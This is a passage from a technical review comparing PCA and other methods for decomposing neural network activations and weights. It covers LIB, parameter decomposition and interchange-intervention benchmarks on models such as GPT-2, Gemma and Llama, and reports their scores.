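| Independent mechanisms | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

ICA scored far higher than the other methods without correlation, when the classes formed distinct clusters and the data were very non-Gaussian, but its score halved at s = 0.2. The score partly recovered at s = 0.1, perhaps because two nearly identical factors behave like one. PCA's score changed little until the strongest correlation. The disjoint method's lead over PCA at s = 0.2 is within the standard errors.

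PCA beat the classifier's own axes at every correlation except the strongest, where they tied. But the comparison favours PCA, because the researchers scored PCA's top four components against the first four of the classifier's six axes, an arbitrary subset.

On photographs of a moving robot arm, one of the two new methods had the best score in seven of twelve settings, and the encoder's own axes were best in the other five. All the scores were low. Leemann and colleagues blame the encoders, whose reconstructions blurred the arm and the object it held.

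The most realistic test used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, trained to recognise 200 bird species. Its embedding has 512 entries, and nobody knows the true factors. Leemann and colleagues extracted 30 components with each method, averaged each component's scores by species, and matched it to the closest of 312 annotated attributes, such as wing colour or beak shape. The first component from the disjoint method ran from black birds to white ones.

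PCA's first component matched an attribute better than any other method's first component, with a rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.70 for the disjoint method. Averaged over all 30 components, PCA's correlation was 0.44, below the disjoint method's 0.56. Leemann and colleagues report that PCA and ICA hardly did better than random directions. The direction of greatest variance can evidently be meaningful even if most later components are not. But these correlations are weak evidence about separation, because a component could match one attribute well while also correlating with others, and several components could match the same attribute.

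### Limits of the guarantees

Real images rarely have disjoint mechanisms. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Independence* that mechanisms are not disjoint if two factors influence the same pixel, which rules out shadows, reflections, transparency and partly hidden objects. They prove that weaker conditions are enough to identify the factors. For instance, if each factor is a single number, the factors can still be identifiable when each shares fewer than half of its pixels with the others. But when they trained autoencoders with a penalty on overlap, training got stuck in bad solutions more often as the true overlap grew.

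Matthes and colleagues also note that right angles are not enough to separate the factors without further assumptions about their distribution, even when g preserves all small distances. This is consistent with the extra condition for independent mechanisms, which requires certain lengths to change, because such a g keeps those lengths fixed.

The embedding must also be a linear mixture of the factors. In one encoder, none of the methods could separate shape from size, most likely because the encoder represented them nonlinearly. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) describes Leemann and colleagues as assuming that the nonlinear mapping g is known in advance. This is slightly unfair, since their methods never use g. But the encoder must already have undone all of g's nonlinearity, which is a strong assumption about a network trained for another purpose.

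DCI measures whether components recover the factors behind the images, not how the network uses them. The gradient methods don't capture this use either, because J_f, like the covariance matrix, does not depend on the later layers. The closest these experiments come to an intervention is a set of pictures that Leemann and colleagues made by moving along one component at a time and decoding the result. Moving along two of a VAE's own axes changed floor and wall colour together, while moving along the directions from the disjoint method changed each largely by itself. So, at least for that decoder, the recovered directions were also separate controls. The researchers did not run a similar test on the classifiers, which would have meant changing one component and checking which class decisions changed.

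## Modular addition, CIFAR-10 and GPT-2: variance compared with use

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a method that uses information about later layers, which PCA and whitening ignore. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) first whitens the activations. Whitened activations stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so LIB uses the next layer to choose one. Its components are uncorrelated, like PCA's, but LIB ranks them by their effect on the next layer instead of by their variance.

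### How the method chooses a rotation

1. Whiten the activations of each layer, z = D^(−1/2)Eᵀx̃, and drop directions with almost no variance.
2. At the last layer, take the ordinary principal components without rescaling them. Then work backwards, one layer at a time.
3. For every input x, compute the Jacobian J(x). It has one row for each component of the next layer, and lists how fast that component changes with each whitened score.
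4. Average J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the inputs to get a matrix M, and find its eigenvectors. These are also the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked on top of each other. The eigenvalue γ of a direction is the average squared change in the next layer's components per small step along it.
5. Rotate the whitened scores to these eigenvectors, drop the directions where γ is close to zero, and multiply each remaining score by √γ.

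The result has zero covariance between components, and each component's variance is its γ.

In the two-neuron example, whitening mixed the sources s₁ and s₂. Suppose the next layer is the last one and its two outputs are 3s₁ and s₂. M then has eigenvalues 9 and 1, with eigenvectors along the two sources, so LIB recovers both. If the outputs are s₁ and s₂, both eigenvalues are 1 and every rotation fits equally well. If the outputs are s₁ and s₁ + s₂, the first LIB component is proportional to 0.851s₁ + 0.526s₂, which is again a mixture, because the eigenvectors of M have to be perpendicular and these two outputs respond to directions 45° apart. LIB therefore shares PCA's problems with equal eigenvalues and non-perpendicular directions, but in LIB these problems concern the directions that the next layer responds to.

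When the step to the last layer is linear, as it is here, LIB's components are the principal components of the output, read one layer earlier. The method offers something new only when that step is nonlinear.

Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how strongly each component affects each component of the next layer. They used integrated gradients, which multiply a component's score by its average gradient as all the scores grow from zero to their actual values. This gives a graph with an edge for every such pair. They then removed edges, weakest first, and counted how many the network needed to keep its accuracy. If a few edges are enough, the components interact sparsely, which makes the network easier to describe.

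### Modular addition

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers (the type of network behind language models) on this task, each from a different random seed. All five reached 100% accuracy.

Earlier research had worked out the algorithm that such networks tend to learn. For inputs x and y and each possible answer a, the network computes cos(2πk(x + y − a)/113) for a few whole-number frequencies k. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when a is the right answer, whether or not the sum wraps around. Adding the cosines for several frequencies makes the right answer stand out more. Good components should therefore each follow one frequency, with up to two components per frequency because a wave can have two independent phases.

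The researchers first looked for components that the rest of the network does not use. In the layer just before the output, PCA returned many of these and LIB returned none. They call this failure of PCA in some sense trivial, because one could instead run PCA after the linear map that follows. In the more interesting case, the layer between the attention step and the MLP, they inspected the first 25 components of each network by hand and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They found about 14 with PCA and 3 with LIB, out of 125 each.

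PCA's dozen highest-variance components were all relevant to these networks. The count of irrelevant components is also rough, and it somewhat favours LIB because both LIB's choice of directions and the edges that determine relevance are based on gradients.

LIB did no better than PCA at separating the frequencies. The table shows how many of the 30 components (the top ten in each of three layers) had more than 90% of their variance in a single wave.

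| Network | LIB | PCA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed 0 | 14 | 16 |
| Seed 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Seed 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Seed 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Seed 4 | 13 | 5 |

LIB's lead of 74 to 68 comes entirely from the last network. Without it, PCA is ahead by 63 to 61.

The PCA theorem given earlier helps explain why PCA does so well. Over the full set of input pairs, waves of different frequencies have exactly zero covariance. If a network also writes them along perpendicular directions with different variances, PCA separates them. It would mix two frequencies whose variances were nearly equal, which may have happened with seed 4. In natural images and text, nothing guarantees that the variables a network uses are uncorrelated.

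To keep 99.9% accuracy, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention step in all five networks. Across the MLP, it needed fewer in three networks and more in the other two. For seed 0, LIB needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP. A variant that uses gradients of the final layer instead of the next one needed 131 and 82, so information from further ahead hardly helped. The researchers also ran a clustering algorithm on the graphs to try to get one cluster per frequency, which mostly worked in one hand-picked network but was unreliable in the others.

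### Animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10

LIB did much better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five MLPs, each with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. These networks are weak classifiers. They labeled 46.6% to 48.4% of test images correctly, compared with 41% for a simple linear method. The researchers expected them to rely on crude cues such as hue and brightness.

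The networks are better at telling animals from vehicles. Adding up the output probabilities within each group gives the right group for 88.2% of images, with an AUROC of 0.946. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen animal scores higher than a randomly chosen vehicle, so 0.5 is guessing. In every layer, including the input pixels, LIB found a single direction almost solely responsible for this distinction. In the final layer, that direction alone has an AUROC of 0.932, nearly as good as the whole network. PCA spread the distinction over several components.

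This is probably because LIB starts from the principal components of the ten outputs. If those outputs vary mainly between animals and vehicles, LIB traces that difference back through the hidden layers. PCA on a hidden layer doesn't take the outputs into account.

The label "animal" or "vehicle" accounts for only 54% of the variance of the LIB component. The rest could be noise or could help with something else, such as telling cats from dogs. To find out, the researchers replaced each image's score with the average score for its true group, which removes everything in the component except the group. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

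Some improvement was expected, because the correction gives the network part of the answer. Without the correction, the network gets the group right 88.2% of the time and the class right 47.6% of the time, so when it gets the group right, it also gets the class right about 54% of the time. An accuracy near 54% is roughly what one would expect if the correction removed nearly all confusion between animals and vehicles and left the network's ability to distinguish classes within each group unchanged. The size of the improvement is therefore good evidence that this component is a separate mechanism, at least in a very small network. The researchers did not report the same correction for a principal component, so the experiment does not show how much worse PCA would have done.

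LIB also needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer of all five networks. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

### Position in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a residual stream with 768 entries. Bushnaq and colleagues used 51 million tokens of web text to whiten its activations, and 512,000 tokens to compute the gradients, which take far more computation.

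The first four LIB components in the middle of the network are uncorrelated, but they all depend on the same variable, a token's position in the text. Position accounts for about 97% of the variance within these four components. The first separates the opening token from all the others, the second changes steadily with position, and the third and fourth oscillate with it. PCA gave very similar results.

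The waves may be an artifact of PCA, which can produce them from anything that varies smoothly along a sequence. The evidence that the network uses the first two components is stronger. In the interaction graph, both have strong edges to most of the attention step's outputs, which makes sense because attention often depends on position. The first token also has an unusually large activation, so the first component strongly affects the rescaling that GPT-2 applies to every activation.

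Apart from components related to position, neither LIB nor PCA gave components that were easy to interpret. One of the better LIB components responded most to the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Nugent" and "Tupperware", but also to tokens that did not fit this description. Another scored highest on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H. Neither pattern predicted which tokens had middling scores, so the highest-scoring examples were a poor guide to what the component represents.

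The graph for GPT-2 was also dense. With either method, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the edges before the model's prediction error rose by 0.1, which they describe as a relatively large increase. LIB allowed slightly more removals than PCA, but the results were noisy. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, LIB consistently gave a sparser graph than PCA. They had used more data for the gradients in that experiment. They did not do the same for GPT-2 because even a similar gain would not have made the graph simple enough to be useful.

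The researchers conclude that LIB does not work on language models in its current form. They suspect this is because LIB assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which would be false under superposition. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Like PCA, LIB also cannot return two variables as separate components if they are correlated in ordinary text. And the researchers had not proved that their rotation gives the sparsest interactions.

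### The argument against decomposing activations alone

The 2025 Apollo Research post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* generalizes the idea behind LIB. It argues that methods which decompose one layer's activations in isolation, whether they use PCA, sparse autoencoders or individual neurons, are likely to find "features of the activations, not features of the model". Features of the activations compactly describe the data in that layer, while features of the model are the ones its later computations use.

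Activations can vary because of structure in the data that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network computes a function of two inputs, and all the data happen to lie on a complicated curve. The activations will show the curve even if the network treats the two inputs as unrelated. Real data contain many such regularities, and a network of limited size can't have learned to use them all.

The network's own arithmetic can also create unused structure. The post gives a hypothetical example of a network that approximates x² with ten hidden units, each computing max(0, wx + b) for its own w and b. The output is a weighted sum of the ten units, so it depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space. The nine directions perpendicular to it are by-products of the calculation. PCA analyzes the activations without using the output weights, so it can't identify which direction those weights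 pick out.

A smaller version shows how badly variance can mislead. Let x be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, equally often, and let four hidden units compute

a₁ = max(0, x), a₂ = max(0, −x), a₃ = max(0, x − 1) and a₄ = max(0, −x − 1).

The output a₁ + a₂ + 2a₃ + 2a₄ is exactly x² for all five inputs, so only the direction (1, 1, 2, 2) matters. The principal components of the four units are as follows.

| Component | Share of variance | Change in the output from moving one unit along it |
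| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 0 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.69 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 1.66 |

The first component roughly tracks x, including its sign. The output weights the units for positive and negative inputs equally, so changes along this component cancel out. Removing it would not change the network's answers, although it holds nearly three quarters of the variance. The fourth component holds about 1% of the variance but affects the answers a good deal.

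Gradients are enough to solve this example. The gradient of the output with respect to the four units is (1, 1, 2, 2) for every input, so M has only one non-zero eigenvalue and LIB returns a single component, x² minus its average. According to the post, one could also read the direction from the output weights. The post therefore describes a harder case, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in superposition, with ten neurons for each. Every function has its own ten-dimensional space, these spaces overlap, and perhaps one direction in each is useful. A decomposition of the activations might return directions that look somewhat meaningful because they cluster around the right spaces, but do not match the ones the network uses.

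In the post's other main example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers respond to colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four directions will assign one to each combination, because then only one direction is active at a time instead of two. The resulting features are real, but each combines two features that the network uses separately.

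PCA can do better than the autoencoder in this case. If the four objects are equally common, colour and shape are uncorrelated, and PCA separates them as long as their directions are perpendicular and their variances differ. But this success also depends on luck, because if the later layers responded to each combination of colour and shape separately, the autoencoder would be right and PCA wrong, with exactly the same activations.

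### Replies to the argument

Several readers of the post thought its examples did not fully support its title. One reply was that "red square" is a perfectly good concept even if the network treats red and square separately. A researcher who knows how red squares and red circles affect the later layers can work out the effect of red. On this view, a decomposition is valuable mainly because people can understand it, and finding the network's exact units matters less.

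Apollo responded that this defence would work equally well for neurons, which describe the activations perfectly and can be combined to give every feature of the model. If a researcher has to study the later layers to work out which combinations matter, the activations alone were not enough. This objection seems right as a claim about mechanisms, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which concepts are present in a layer.

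Another reader objected to giving up activations in favour of weights. Even if you fully understand the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, you can't tell whether it is safe unless you know what A and B are, because the same weights could be harmless on one set of inputs and dangerous on another. This is a good reason to keep studying data, but it doesn't justify methods that use only one layer's activations. LIB, for example, uses data and later layers together.

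Readers also discussed transcoders with Apollo. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it contains some information about what the layer computes. One reader suggested that a transcoder could find the x² feature. Apollo thought it probably could, although it might have to combine many of its directions. Another reader pointed out that transcoders share other problems with autoencoders. If a layer merely rotates data that lie on a curve, a transcoder will still cut the curve into segments and learn a direction for each, even though the layer's computation doesn't depend on the curve. Apollo agreed that standard transcoders fail in such cases.

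One reply proposed using interventions to check which features the model uses. They would show that the first component in the table above has no effect on the output. They are less good at distinguishing an approximately right direction from an exactly right one. The second component moves the output by 2.69 per unit, compared with 3.16 for the true direction. An experimenter who tried only the second component would see a strong effect and might not test any others. That component's scores also have a correlation of 0.99 with x², even though it points 32° away from the direction the network uses.

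The post does not claim decisive proof, and it concedes that sparse autoencoders sometimes separate features that belong apart. If an object had three active features of one kind and three of another, describing every pairing would take nine active directions, while describing the features separately would take six, so the sparsity penalty would favor the separate description. But the sparsest description is not necessarily the one the network uses.

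### Decomposing the weights

A more radical option is to decompose the network's weights. The weights define everything the network can do with an activation, so decomposing them cannot leave out how later layers use it. Two such methods appeared in 2025, first Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition and then Stochastic Parameter Decomposition. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a third, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), to a complete small language model.

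VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each piece responds to one direction, v_c, in the incoming activation and writes along one direction, u_c, in the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down so that each token needs as few pieces as possible.

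VPD can treat pieces as unnecessary only if weakening or removing them in any combination wouldn't change the model's output much. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel, removing both has no effect but removing either one alone does, so VPD has to count both as necessary. Testing every combination is infeasible, so training tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

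The model in the experiment has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD had 38,912 pieces available for the model's 24 matrices and used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 necessary for any one token. The number in use hardly changed when the researchers made between half and four times as many pieces available. Transcoders, by contrast, keep splitting broad features into narrower ones when given a larger dictionary. The stability of VPD's count suggests that its pieces reflect something about the model and not just the number available.

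Some pieces also passed causal tests. One piece in the second layer is active on almost every token and appears to direct attention to the tokens just before the current one. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every attention head that had focused on them. (Attention heads are the parallel units that carry information from one token to another.) A mechanism spread over several heads would be hard to find by studying them one at a time.

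The replacement is far from exact. With all the pieces switched on, the model's prediction error is 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only the necessary pieces, it is between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model reached after about 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition also breaks down under a search for damaging combinations. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the output differs from the original, is 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160 steps, compared with 67 when all the weights are set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

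In one of their case studies, the model is given "The princess lost" and assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. The researchers found six pieces that raise this to 0.895 when everything else is switched off. Some of the six carry the information that a princess is female, and others detect a verb that often comes before a pronoun. But when an adversary can partly restore the other pieces, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. With a set of 150 pieces, the probability under the same test is 0.443. So the six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they describe only a small part of how the model arrives at it. The same caution applies to experiments that keep only the top principal components and set the rest to zero.

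The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing the output of one piece so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers admit they picked a favourable case, since a handful of the model's pieces deal almost exclusively with emoticons.

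Some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the score along v_c was strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately for a similar reason.

Unlike PCA and LIB, VPD does not require its pieces to be uncorrelated, but it still depends on the data to separate mechanisms. Suppose two pieces of the same matrix are both fully necessary on the same tokens, and on all other tokens the activations have no component along either piece's v_c. Training may switch the pieces off separately on those other tokens, but this has no effect because neither piece contributes there. Only their sum then matters, and many other pairs have the same sum, just as many rotations fit the same whitened data. Telling these pairs apart requires text in which the model uses one mechanism without the other.

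## Language models with known causal variables

When researchers know which variables a task involves, they can write pairs of prompts that differ in one variable but not in another, and then find out which components carry the difference. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark built on this idea. One of its two tracks compares ways of dividing up a layer's activations, including PCA, SAEs and the layer's plain dimensions, whereas SAEBench, another benchmark, covers only SAEs. MIB's scores depend entirely on interventions, so a component's variance and interpretability don't affect them.

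### Swapping one variable between two prompts

Each task comes with a causal model, a short procedure that the language model may or may not follow. For two-digit addition, the procedure adds the ones digits, carries a one if the sum is ten or more, and adds the carry to the tens digits. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47.

An interchange intervention gives one variable the value it has on another input:

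1. Work through the procedure for 17 + 25, but use the carry from 30 + 47. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit stays 2, so the answer is 32.
2. Run the language model on 30 + 47 and save its activation x_c at one layer and token.
3. Run the model on 17 + 25, where the activation at that place is x_b. Replace the components under test with their values from x_c, and let the later layers finish the calculation.
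4. Check whether the model answers 32.

The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the model and the procedure give the same answer. It excludes pairs where the model gets either prompt wrong without intervention.

The model produced every replacement value, so this test is more realistic than setting a component to zero. But the combination of values can still be unnatural, such as the cosine of one angle paired with the sine of another.

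The multiple-choice tasks have two variables, the position of the right option and the letter that labels it. Suppose the first prompt labels its options A to D and the fourth is right, while the second prompt labels them K to N and the second option is right. Copying the position from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to B, and copying the letter should change it to L. Of these tasks, MCQA asks only for the colour of an object that the prompt has just described, and ARC (Easy) asks school science questions. RAVEL, a separate task, asks for the country, continent or language of a city, and changing one of these facts must leave the other two unchanged.

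### How labels help every method

PCA returns thousands of components, with no indication of which ones represent the carry. To choose, Mueller and colleagues train a mask, which gives each component a number between 0 and 1. Let the columns of the orthogonal matrix E be the components, and let M be a diagonal matrix with the mask on its diagonal. The new activation is

x_new = x_b + EMEᵀ(x_c − x_b).

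Training adjusts the mask so that the model's output after the swap matches the procedure's answer as often as possible, while a schedule pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1. The researchers train masks over SAE features and plain dimensions in the same way.

The mask is therefore supervised, even when the components are not. PCA's score shows how well its axes work once labelled examples have picked out the useful ones. The mask can also select any number of components. The variable might be spread over hundreds of them, so a good score does not mean that any single component is a mechanism.

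Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the labels to learn the directions themselves. It starts from k random orthogonal directions, the columns of a matrix U, and trains them on the same objective, with UUᵀ in place of EMEᵀ. The researchers set k to 16 for the carry and the position of the correct option, to an eighth of the layer's dimensions for facts about cities, and to half the layer's dimensions for the answer letter. With k = 16, DAS learns 36,864 numbers in Gemma-2-2B, while a mask over the same layer has 2,304.

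DAS does not find individual axes either. Rotating the k directions among themselves leaves UUᵀ unchanged, so the method identifies only the subspace they span. Like PCA, it also requires its directions to be orthogonal. In the two-neuron example, where x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂, no swap along a single direction can change s₁ correctly and leave s₂ alone. Swapping along (1, 0) leaves s₂ alone but changes s₁ by the wrong amount, while swapping along (1, −1) changes s₁ correctly but disturbs s₂.

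### When a rotation matters

If the mask selects every component, M is the identity and so is EMEᵀ. The whole activation then comes from the second prompt, whichever axes E contains. The benchmark calls this case the full-vector baseline.

The choice of axes matters when the mask leaves some dimensions out. Suppose two neurons with activations x₁ and x₂ encode the variables a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and b = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. With plain dimensions, a mask of zeros and ones can only swap whole neurons. If the two prompts differ by Δa and Δb, swapping only the first neuron changes both variables by (Δa + Δb)/2. After a 45° rotation, a and b are the axes, so the mask can swap a and keep b.

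Mueller and colleagues added no penalty for selecting many components. The prompt pairs favor a smaller selection, because swapping every component also changes variables that should stay the same.

Rescaling the axes doesn't affect this test. Dividing a score by its standard deviation, swapping it and multiplying it back gives the same activation as swapping the unscaled score, so PCA whitening would give the same result as PCA. ZCA whitening could give a different result, because the directions used to compute its scores generally differ from the directions in which changing those scores moves the activation.

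### Scores by task and model

The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the right answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Plain", "PCA" and "SAE" all use a trained mask. Gemma is Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, Llama is Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen has half a billion. The researchers had no SAEs for Qwen.

| Task and variable | Model | DAS | Plain | PCA | SAE | Full vector |
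| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC, letter | Gemma | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| ARC, letter | Llama | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| ARC, position | Gemma | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| ARC, position | Llama | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| MCQA, letter | Gemma | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
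| MCQA, letter | Llama | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| MCQA, letter | Qwen | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| MCQA, position | Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| MCQA, position | Llama | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| MCQA, position | Qwen | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| City, continent | Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
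| City, continent | Llama | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City, country | Gemma | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| City, country | Llama | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City, language | Gemma | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| City, language | Llama | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Addition, carry | Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
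| Addition, carry | Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in 17 of the 18 rows, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that learns its directions from the causal model. Mueller and colleagues treat it as a target for the unsupervised methods.

Plain dimensions have a higher average than SAE features in all 16 rows where the researchers tested SAE features. Principal components beat plain dimensions in only two rows, by one and three points, both for the position of the correct option in ARC.

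The last task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The causal model predicts how strongly GPT-2 prefers one name to the other, so the score is a mean squared error, where lower is better. For the position of the subject ("John"), the error is 2.20 with DAS, 2.22 with plain dimensions and 2.24 with PCA. For the subject's name, it is 2.08, 2.35 and 2.33 respectively. PCA and plain dimensions have almost the same error for both variables.

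PCA tends to rank unused directions highly, as in the x² example, but this does no harm here because the benchmark's mask can select a component however little variance it has. If PCA does worse than plain dimensions when data is plentiful, the likely problem is the directions of its axes.

PCA trails plain dimensions by three to six points in all six rows of this task, possibly because the facts about cities are strongly correlated. A city's country determines its continent and largely determines its language. PCA tends to gather shared variance into a few components, which may then mix the three facts, and the mask can only include or exclude each component whole. Plain dimensions may spread the facts over many axes in different proportions, which would give the mask finer choices. This explanation is only a guess. There is no obvious reason to expect the residual stream's plain dimensions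 to be better than any other axes, and the benchmark did not include randomly rotated ones, which would show whether PCA's axes are worse than arbitrary ones.

### Where PCA beats SAEs and where it fails

PCA beats SAE features by 8 to 17 points in the four ARC rows. SAE features lead by one to three points on facts about cities, and by more on the answer letter in MCQA. Mueller and colleagues say that only swapping the full vector does worse than SAE features, with MCQA as the notable exception. That is a little harsh, because PCA averages lower than SAE features in ten of the 16 rows where both have scores.

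SAEs are also at a disadvantage in this test because they rebuild activations imperfectly, and the researchers add back the missing part of the original prompt's activation. Even a mask that selects every SAE feature therefore leaves some of the original activation in place. This matters most when the whole activation should be swapped. In the last layer, for example, the activation at the final token already determines the answer letter, so swapping the full vector is bound to succeed. In ARC, the full vector reaches 100% at its best layer in both models and PCA reaches 98% and 100%, but SAE features reach only 89% and 94%.

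On MCQA, PCA trails plain dimensions by 17 points on average, compared with about 3 points on the other tasks in the table. MCQA has only about 100 training examples, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that this harmed the principal components. A hundred activations have at most 99 components with any variance, far fewer than Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and a mask over those components cannot swap anything outside the space they span.

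The other scores support this explanation. A mask over a complete set of axes could select all of them and match the full-vector baseline. On the answer letter in MCQA, PCA falls below that baseline in all three models, so either the components do not span the layer's activation space or the mask failed to generalise from so few examples. PCA also trails plain dimensions by more on the letter (21 to 27 points) than on the position (6 to 13 points), as one would expect if the letter takes up more dimensions. On ARC, which has the same two variables but thousands of training examples, PCA stays within four points of plain dimensions. PCA's failure on MCQA is therefore weak evidence against its axes in general.

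### The carry that may not exist

No method found a convincing carry variable. Gemma's scores are at chance, and Llama's show only faint signs of success. Llama encodes a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma splits it into digits, which may explain why their scores differ.

Even Llama's partial success is doubtful, because half of the prompt pairs differ only in whether there is a carry. For example, 17 + 25 might be paired with 11 + 21, which has no carry and sums to 32. Swapping the carry into the first sum should give 32, but so would swapping the tens digit of the answer, so the test cannot distinguish the two. Pairing 17 + 25 with 30 + 47 would distinguish them, because swapping the carry gives 32 while swapping the tens digit of 77 gives 72. On randomly chosen pairs like this one, even DAS failed completely. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the middle layers probably represent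 the tens digit of the answer.

These models may add without using a carry, or they may represent the carry nonlinearly, so that no set of directions can capture it. In either case, PCA would have no linear representation of the carry to find, so a low score on this task would not count against PCA. In the other tasks, DAS succeeds, which shows that the variables exist in some linear form.

### Nonlinear methods and local regions

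Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to improve on these scores. One team entered this track, with two extensions of DAS (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The simpler extension passes the features through tanh, a function that flattens large values. The other adds a small MLP during training.

On facts about cities in Llama, the simpler method raised the average from 75 to 84 for continents, from 58 to 70 for countries and from 63 to 72 for languages. The MLP version did about equally well, so most of the gain does not depend on the extra network. Both methods improved MCQA scores by at most four points. On the carry in Llama, the simpler method scored 53, against 54 for ordinary DAS.

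A flexible nonlinear map might compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the language model. In that case, a successful swap would reveal more about the map than about the model. Arad and colleagues raise this concern and call for further checks that the model uses the features. PCA does not carry this risk because it can only rotate the model's existing activations.

In February 2026, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, tried a different departure from PCA. They dropped the assumption that one set of axes suits the whole activation space. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, divides the space into regions, and an activation in region k has the form

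x = μ_k + W_k z + ε.

Here μ_k is the region's centre, the columns of W_k are a few directions of variation within it, z is a vector of independent standard normal scores, and ε is noise. One region in Llama covers uses of the word "National". Moving an activation to its centre promotes words such as "Museum" and "Association", while one direction within the region promotes words related to sports leagues and another, words related to committees.

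PCA cannot separate these two kinds of variation, because the covariance of the whole dataset is the average covariance within regions plus the covariance of the regions' centres. The principal components diagonalise the sum, so in general they are not the principal components of either part.

Shafran and colleagues tested their method on two of the benchmark's tasks. They trained a mask to select among the centres and directions, as Mueller and colleagues did for principal components.

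| Variable | Gemma, PCA | Gemma, regions | Gemma, DAS | Llama, PCA | Llama, regions | Llama, DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City, continent | 70.0 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| City, language | 56.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 57.0 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| City, country | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 54.0 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| MCQA, position | 77.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 74.3 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

Regions beat PCA by 7 to 16 points on facts about cities, and for continents they slightly outperform DAS. On MCQA, they are slightly ahead of PCA in Gemma and slightly behind it in Llama. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the researchers took the PCA and DAS scores from the earlier paper but measured their own on the benchmark's validation data. A mixture of many regions can also give the mask far more directions to choose from than PCA does.

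A follow-up experiment in Gemma tested where the improvement comes from by making only the centres available to the mask. The scores for cities barely changed (86 for continents, 64 for languages and 59 for countries), but the score on MCQA fell from 80 to 39. Apparently, the region an activation falls in encodes the facts about a city, while variation within regions largely encodes the position of the right option.

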